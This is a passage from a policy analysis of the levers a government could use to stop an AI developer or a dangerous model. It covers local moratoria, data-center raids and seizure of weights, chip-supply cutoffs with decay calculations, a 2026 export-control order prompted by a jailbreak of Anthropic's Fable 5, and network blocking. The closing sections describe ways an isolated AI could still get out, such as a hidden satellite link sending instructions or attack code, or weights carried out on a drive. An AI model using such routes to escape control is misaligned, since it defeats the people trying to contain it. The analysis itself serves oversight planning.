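Officials can also hold up a whole group of projects without ruling on any of them. In August 2026 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of the Texas data centers waiting for grid connections, which paused the next stage of the state's grid-connection study. He needed no new law, and sites already connected kept running.

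Cities and counties can impose moratoria, during which they stop accepting or approving data center applications, often for six months or a year, while they write new rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed data center. There is no official national count of these moratoria. A developer can usually move to the next county, although it loses time and perhaps the best land. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid, but it would require a legislature or governor willing to give up the investment.

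The federal government has been trying to speed up approvals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. In October 2026 FERC proposed an easier path for gas pipelines (Howland 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). Congress is considering a bipartisan permitting bill, but Heatmap suggests it may be irrelevant to the largest data centers. Much of what has held up Project Jupiter supports that suspicion, because the land refusals and the air permit were state matters.

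Building on federal land removes some local obstacles, since counties generally can't zone land the federal government owns. But it also makes the federal government the landlord, so a developer that built there to avoid a hostile county would need its goodwill for the length of the lease.

The division of authority limits a president who wants to slow a developer as much as one who wants to help it. Congress can override many state rules, but the Constitution bars the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out its policies. The president therefore could not make an Indiana county reject Amazon's next building. A state that valued the jobs and taxes could keep approving projects while the federal government tried to hold them back.

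If several states did refuse new sites, the effect would be much like a long wait for a grid connection. A developer that relies on constant expansion would fall behind its rivals, but one that already had superhuman AI would keep all its existing computing power and have months to find another site.

### Entering the building

American officials normally need a warrant to enter a data center against its operator's wishes. A judge can issue one the same day, even by phone, if agents show probable cause to believe that the building contains evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The warrant must describe what they may take. A federal magistrate's warrant normally covers only one court district, so raids on data centers in New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene would take three warrants. Agents may enter without a warrant when waiting would put lives at risk, which could plausibly apply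 if an AI were carrying out a cyberattack on a hospital or a power plant.

The people officers meet at the gate during a raid might not work for the AI developer. At Project Jupiter, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the site, Oracle is the tenant, and OpenAI will use the computing capacity that Oracle hosts. The guards, electricians and technicians in such a building usually work for the landlord, the cloud company or their contractors, so they have little reason to risk arrest for OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff might first learn of a raid when their programs stop responding.

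Engineers operate a data center's chips over the network, so if officials sent everyone home and locked the doors, the computing could continue until something important broke. To stop it sooner, they would also have to cut the site's network links or its power.

Removing the equipment is slow because one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs well over a ton and is plumbed into a liquid cooling system, and a large site has thousands of racks. The state could more easily leave the machines in place under guard. American authorities did something like this in January 2012, when they shut down the file-sharing service Megaupload, which leased more than 1,000 servers from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. Agents copied some of the data and left the servers in place. Carpathia later complained that keeping them cost it $9,000 a day.

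A warrant for evidence doesn't give the government ownership of what it seizes. The company can ask a judge to return its property, and to keep the chips for their own use, officials would need another legal basis and would generally have to pay. They would also find it hard to convince a judge that 300,000 chips were all evidence. But even a search that a judge later found too broad could keep a site offline for days or weeks.

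### What the building contains

If the government takes possession of a company's building, the company loses the chips inside but not the model, because it will almost certainly have copies elsewhere.

It is harder for the state to get a usable copy of the weights for itself. A careful developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere. The weights have to be readable inside the chips while the model is running, but that copy disappears when the power goes off. The FBI faced a similar problem in 2013 with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. Agents distracted him in a San Francisco library to grab his laptop while it was open and unlocked. At a data center, agents would have to cut the outside network links while keeping the power and cooling on, and then get past whatever protections the chips had. With a few minutes' warning, the company's staff could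 erase the keys remotely, although destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Even if officials had the chips and readable weights, they would still need the developer's software and people who understood it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 300,000 chips would have a fault about every ten minutes. The cloud company's technicians could replace broken parts, but officials would need the developer's own researchers to restart a training run and judge whether it was still going well.

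Serving a finished model is less vulnerable to faults than training one. If each copy runs on about 25 chips, a fault stops only that copy. With help from the cloud company and a few of the developer's engineers, a government could probably keep a seized model answering questions for its own agencies. Training a better model would take many more of those engineers, and a warrant for the building can't compel them to work.

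## What happens when the supply of new chips stops

A government can stop new chips from reaching a developer without touching its existing data centers. The developer can keep running the chips it has, but its rivals will keep buying more. Within about six months, their computing power would roughly double relative to the developer's.

### From design to data center

The table follows the usual route of an AI chip to an American data center in 2026. Most of it comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

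| Step | Main companies | Where it mostly happens | What Washington can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Press the designer to turn a customer away |
| Fabrication | TSMC, using machines from ASML | Taiwan (ASML is Dutch) | Ask an ally for help |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mainly South Korea | Press Micron, which is American |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Ask an ally for help |
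| Server assembly | Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron | Taiwan and Mexico | Threaten tariffs |
| Customs | Importers and customs officers | US border | Ban, tax or hold the shipment |
| Installation | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | Order the cloud company to give the chips to someone else |

Fabrication puts the circuits onto a disc of silicon and takes roughly three months. Packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. That memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers of this memory have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A developer that lost its place in the queue could not simply switch to another supplier.

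Server assembly has moved closer to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, Mexico 34.5% and China 2%, with Mexico ahead of Taiwan in the second quarter. TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, but the great majority of AI servers still cross the US border.

A developer that uses several kinds of chip is harder to cut off through a single chip designer. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so a refusal by Nvidia alone would not stop its growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s. But all three designers are American and depend on TSMC.

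### Stopping chips at the border

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. Presidents used it to ban imports of Iranian oil in 1979 and Libyan oil in 1982. On January 14, 2026, President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips. The tariff took effect just after midnight, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*.

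So far the tariff has hardly affected AI developers, because chips for US data centers are exempt. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid little of the tariff on them. The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department owed the president a review of the data center chip market by July 1 but had not published one by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The administration has since reportedly been preparing a broader tariff that would cover servers.

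*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology industry lobby group CCIA, estimates that a 25% tariff would work like a 15.6% tax on data center construction and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. CCIA is campaigning against the tariff, so its estimate may be high. A general tariff is also a poor way to discipline one company. Anthropic's American rivals would pay it too, so Anthropic would lose ground only to developers abroad.

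The exemption could be a more precise tool because it depends on where a chip is going, and the proclamation allows officials to require importers to certify the destination. The Commerce Department could try to reject certificates for chips meant for one developer, but it would then have to explain to a judge why a chip threatens national security when Anthropic uses it but not when Google does. The importer is also often a cloud company or server maker, which may not decide who gets the machines until they have arrived.

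Customs officers can hold a shipment without any proclamation. After an importer presents goods for examination, officers have five working days to release or detain them. If they reach no final decision within 30 days, the goods legally count as refused, and the importer can protest and then go to the Court of International Trade. In 2022 officers held more than 1,000 shipments of solar equipment in about four months over suspected forced labor. A similar hold on servers could delay a new data center by a couple of months, even if the importer eventually won.

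### Pressure on the designer and the cloud company

Nvidia has strong reasons to please the US government. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain sales to China in exchange for export licenses. Officials who wanted to slow a developer might only need to ask Nvidia to move that developer's orders down the waiting list. Nvidia already chooses among buyers because demand exceeds supply, so the developer would struggle to prove that the government caused the delay.

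Officials could also go to the cloud companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If Amazon gave its next shipment of chips to other customers, Anthropic would get none of those chips, even if every server had cleared customs.

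Such a refusal could breach Amazon's contract with Anthropic, so Amazon would want a formal order to protect itself. The Defense Production Act has let presidents put government orders ahead of private ones, and it shields suppliers from lawsuits over the resulting delays. But Congress must periodically renew this priority power, which covers only orders that serve national defense. The government would have a better case if it wanted the chips for its own use than if it only wanted to keep them from Anthropic.

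### How China steers chip purchases

Two governments can cut off Chinese developers' supply of chips. The United States restricts sales to them, and Beijing decides which of the remaining chips they may buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Beijing wants these companies to support Chinese chipmakers, in which it is investing close to $100 billion through a state fund.

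Epoch AI expects many developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese chips are also scarce. Huawei made only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, and its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Beijing could use the same methods against a single developer. It could tell Huawei which companies to supply and tell customs officers which shipments to refuse, without publishing an order that the developer could challenge. An American developer could challenge a tariff notice or customs decision in court, but informal pressure on Nvidia would leave it with about as little recourse as a Chinese developer.

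Smuggling has weakened American restrictions on chip exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time. But these buyers were evading a foreign government, while an American developer would have to run smuggled chips in a data center that its own government could inspect.

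### How fast chips fail

Once deliveries stop, a developer has to live with the chips it has, and some of them will break. The most quoted failure rate is 9% a year, which Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes to Meta's study of its Llama model. It seems to come from the same 54-day log of Llama 3's training described earlier. Meta blamed 148 of the interruptions on faulty chips and 72 on their memory, which gives:

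(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 chips × 365 ÷ 54 days ≈ 0.09 a year

This calculation counts each of those interruptions as a lost chip, although many chips work again after a restart or repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a smaller study with 256 chips, restarts resolved 73%. The paper also cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, but such an error can stop a program without damaging the chip.

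Large training jobs can also tolerate frequent faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips in which memory faults caused 155 interruptions and faulty processors caused 50. The job still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, the worst recent figure. The vendor had to repair many of those failures. If a cutoff also stopped spare parts and repairs, a loss of 5% a month would compound to 46% in a year. Technicians could reduce that by taking working parts from broken servers. The January tariff exempts repairs and replacements, so a government that wanted this effect would have to block them.

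Cloud companies report that chips last much longer. The blogger Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies benefit when investors believe that chips last, but their claims suggest that the 9% figure for permanent losses is more likely too high than too low.

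### When chips become outdated

Some critics quoted by Gulf News give AI chips a realistic life of only two or three years, mostly for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output, even if it still works perfectly.

Epoch AI measures how long a chip design stays in use for the largest models. It counts the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training compute. The median is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

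A developer that can't buy new chips has little reason to retire old ones, because they can still earn far more than their electricity costs. An H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 11 cents an hour to power, and customers have paid around $2 an hour to rent one. Rental prices also rose by about 30% in early 2026. The developer would still be at a disadvantage during a cutoff, because rivals would get more computing power from each new chip and each megawatt.

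### How quickly the company falls behind

Suppose a company receives no new chips and loses a share *f* of its computing power each year, while its rivals' computing power multiplies by *g* each year. After *t* years, its computing power relative to theirs, as a fraction of what it was at the start, is:

relative compute = ((1 − f) ÷ g)^t

With *f* = 0.09 and *g* = 3, the company has 0.91 ÷ 3, or about 0.30, of its original relative position after a year. After six months it has the square root of that, about 0.55. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so *g* already includes both the advantage of newer chips and the growth in the number of chips.

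A growth factor of 3 fits the AI industry as a whole. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The leading developers have grown faster. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected about the same growth from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A lower factor of 2.5 is also plausible, because Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's stock have grown by that factor each year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the stock itself will slow towards the same rate.

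| Assumptions | f | g | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals grow like the whole industry | 0.09 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Rivals grow like OpenAI | 0.09 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Slower rivals and fewer failures | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Rivals grow like OpenAI, no repairs | 0.46 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The rivals' growth causes most of the decline. Even if no chip failed, the result in the first row would be 0.33 after a year instead of 0.30.

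The decline could be steeper for an AI company that mainly runs agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times, because new chips also have better memory and connections. At that rate, the company's capacity relative to the world's would fall to about a fifth of its starting level after a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. If OpenAI's supply had stopped then and the other two had quadrupled their computing power each year, Anthropic would have caught up in about three months and SpaceXAI in about eight. These estimates have wide ranges, but even with OpenAI at the top of its range and Anthropic at the bottom, Anthropic would have caught up in about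 eight months.

After that year, OpenAI would still have had about 1.59 million H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 63,000 copies of the trillion-weight model described earlier, compared with about 70,000 at the start. It would have lost less than 0.2% of its chips in the first week. A chip cutoff could therefore prevent a company from staying ahead over the next year, but it would do almost nothing to stop a dangerous model that the company was already running.

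### Stockpiles and rented chips

A company could prepare for a cutoff by storing chips. Even without deliberate storage, some chips are in reserve because they take time to install. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. An import ban would not affect uninstalled chips already in the country, so a developer might keep growing for another three to six months. An order to the cloud companies could stop those chips too.

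A larger stockpile would be expensive and would not last long. With a second set of chips as large as the one it was running, a developer could keep up for only about six months with rivals that quadrupled their computing power each year. It would also need buildings and electricity to run the extra chips. In storage, they would earn nothing and become outdated. The developer would also have trouble buying so many because memory makers are sold out.

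Renting existing chips is easier. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a developer that couldn't get new chips could take over capacity from other customers. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in 2026, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what it had been using at the end of 2025.

To close this gap, the government would have to stop new rentals as well as new chips. Orders to the biggest cloud companies would cover most of the market, but many smaller owners hold the rest. Some are abroad, where Chinese developers already rent chips they can't import. An American developer would find less to rent there, since 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

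The company could also move its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between the two in 2025. If it stopped serving customers, it could double its research capacity within days and make up for about six months of its rivals' growth, but it would lose most of its revenue and could do this only once.

### Getting more from the same chips

Better software lets a company do more with the chips it has. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed set of chips becomes about 2.8 times as useful each year, or 2.6 times as useful if 9% of the chips fail. A developer could therefore keep making much better models even if it received no new chips.

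But its rivals would be improving their software too. If theirs improved at the usual rate and their computing power quadrupled each year, the developer would have to halve its computing needs about every three months, instead of every eight, to keep its relative position. AI that automated research might make this possible, though the research itself uses many chips. Egan points out that companies need computing power for the experiments that lead to more efficient models.

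The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how far a company can get with a restricted supply of chips. It released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1. R1 performed about as well as o1 and used much less computing power than comparable Western models. Even so, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek also had o1 as an example to follow, and many people believe that it drew on OpenAI's know-how. An American leader that lost its chip supply would have no more advanced model to learn from until a rival overtook it.

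## Export-control orders and network cutoffs that stop a model reaching its users

Cutting off a developer's chip supply takes months to have much effect, but a government can take a finished model away from its users in a day. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic by sending it a letter.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

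On Thursday evening Amazon gave officials a report that its researchers had jailbroken Anthropic's model, getting around its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The 90-minute deadline cited in many reports came in a phone call before the written order, according to people at or close to Anthropic. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The models were still running when that deadline passed. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive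 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five after the letter.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A willful violation of US export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

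The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' passports, it could have kept much of its American business. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so it did not lose all its revenue.

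### The argument over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A source told Albergotti (2026) that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic believed the main reason for the export limits was Amazon's report.

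Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate.

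The government's supporters saw the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level of danger.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but weaker evidence about the next one. Officials were worried about the powerful model behind the safeguards, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for that risk, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

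Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law with a transparent and fair process. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June 9 release several times and that nobody had objected.

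### How export law reached a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can also tell one company by private letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used them to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was new.

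The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

The difficult legal question is what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Fable 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possible answers, which would affect very different numbers of people.

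| What counts as the export | Who would need a license | How well it fits existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive such answers | Arguably, for some answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and employee | Poorly |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose the broadest version of the export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

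The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The government's best counterargument is that rivals can use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of copying a model through its answers is similar.

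Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, which is hard to apply to a user in Canada. The second was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The same part of the act sets up an interagency process to identify such technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

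On June 23, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so the customer had to argue that the department had exceeded its legal authority. That argument was reasonably strong, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to suspend.

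### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within days. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide, who had been without it for about 18 days.

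Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

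Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them before release. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and share its findings on misuse before publishing them. It offered dedicated teams and significant computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years, so the concessions were smaller than they appear.

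The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports. While preparing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Who gets new models first

The June order also changed how other developers behaved. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and, by its terms, created no licensing system. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

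In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House was dictating which organizations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Previously, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the partners in a similar program, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) reports that under a new government program called Gold Eagle, the companies would need the government's approval before adding a partner.

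Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official who denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be true in law, but after June, any developer that refused a request knew the Commerce Department could act against it within an afternoon. One person told Axios that the order had created a licensing system in practice because companies would no longer defy the White House.

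In early August the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. The administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

Approval before release is easier for a government to use than a recall, because no customers depend on the model yet. But it gives officials little control over what the developer does with the model in the meantime. The government's request did not stop OpenAI's researchers from using GPT-5.6 while approval was pending.

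### How far the order reached inside the company

The June order affected Anthropic's internal use because it covered the company's foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic kept them from using the two models. In Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says some of them had probably worked on the model they could no longer use. He says the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

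Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people lost access. One study found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, but many are citizens or permanent residents, so the order would have applied to a smaller share. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked whether several prominent foreign-born employees would lose access, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

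Lutnick's June 26 letter partly lifted the restriction on staff before the public got Fable 5 back. It let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. Since the two share an underlying model, this probably restored most of what the researchers needed.

The order did not stop American employees from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for research. In its first statement, Anthropic promised to disable the models for customers, but in its later account it referred to "all users", so it is unclear whether American researchers kept access. The order also named only those two models, so foreign staff could have kept working on any newer model Anthropic had in development.

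A stricter order could cover every model a developer has, including unreleased ones. Each foreign employee would then need a separate license and could not use the models until officials approved it. This could badly slow a company that relied on foreign researchers, but it would matter much less to one whose superhuman AI could do the research under the supervision of a few American citizens. The order would also be hard to enforce. Customers notice at once when a model is withdrawn, but officials would need access logs or an informant to find out who was using one inside the company.

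### Blocking a service on the network

Anthropic switched off the two models itself. If it had refused, officials could have turned to the companies that connect it to its users. American export law also punishes anyone who knowingly helps with a violation, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had good reason to remove the models from their cloud marketplaces.

| Where to block | Who can do it | What it stops | What still gets through |
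|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Everything running in the developer's account, within minutes | Copies at other hosts |
| App store | Apple, Google | New downloads and updates | Installed apps and the website |
| Domain name | Registry, such as Verisign for .com | The usual web address, within about two days | Traffic to a new address |
| Users' internet providers | Comcast, AT&T and others | Direct connections from homes and offices | Users who disguise their traffic |
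| Network links to the data center | The networks that carry its traffic | Most outside connections, within minutes | Private and satellite links |

Registries keep the central lists that computers use to look up domain names such as anthropic.com. A US court can order Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the .com registry, to redirect any .com address, although computers that have stored the old destination may keep using it for up to two days. The developer can then register another name in a country that won't cooperate with the court.

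Blocking the data center itself is more thorough. Networks on the internet exchange traffic under arrangements called peering, or pay larger networks to carry it. Each network announces which addresses it can reach. If all the networks connected to a data center stop announcing its addresses, traffic from the rest of the internet can't reach it. A large data center usually connects to several networks, so officials would have to order all of them to stop.

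The US government has no general power to order networks to cut off a model from its users. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war, but no president has used it against the internet. An order against one company's service would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

Congress can create a narrower power, as it did for TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A 2024 law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting the app. TikTok went offline in the United States late on January 18, 2025. It returned after about half a day, when President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement, but Apple and Google did not put it back in their stores until February 13. The law applies only to apps controlled from countries such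 as China and Russia, so it could not be used against an American AI company.

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored service on April 28 after adding privacy notices and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the software platform GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply. Many of the people who most wanted ChatGPT probably went without it for only a few days.

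DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on January 29, 2025, and the next day Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on the use of Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could still use it at first. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so other companies could offer the model on their own computers. A government can't recall a model by blocking the developer's service once other people have the weights.

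National shutdowns let less traffic through. Iran cut off nearly all international internet access on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and began restoring it about three weeks later. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 1% of normal. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, though the government tried to jam the network. A shutdown like this also stops almost everyone else's business. An American president who only wanted to isolate a few data centers would do much less damage by cutting their links.

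### A data center without an internet connection

A network cutoff stops almost all of a developer's sales, because customers need a working address for the service, a way to pay and confidence that it will stay available. VPNs might keep some individuals connected, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to run its software on a service that the government is trying to block.

Research can continue during a network cutoff, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data center, and most of the data and software the run needs are usually already on site. Engineers would have to work in the building to control the run. The cutoff would slow their work and keep the developer from combining results from several sites, but each site could still run thousands of copies of a model to write code and test ideas.

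Officials who feared what the AI might do outside the company would need a nearly perfect cutoff, because text takes up so little space. A model that writes 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second produces about 400 bytes a second, or 3.2 kilobits. A satellite terminal that can send 20 megabits a second could in principle carry the output of about 6,000 copies at once:

20,000 kilobits ÷ 3.2 kilobits ≈ 6,250

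One hidden terminal could not serve millions of customers, but it could send instructions to people outside or code for a cyberattack. Sending the weights of the two-terabyte model described earlier would take more than nine days at the same speed, though an employee could carry them out on a drive in a few minutes.

Cutting every link would also make it harder for the government to see what the AI was doing, because the cloud company monitors much of its equipment remotely. Officials who wanted to isolate a dangerous AI would therefore need inspectors inside the building, or a monitored link that the developer could not use for anything else.

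## Bank accounts, sanctions and government blacklisting

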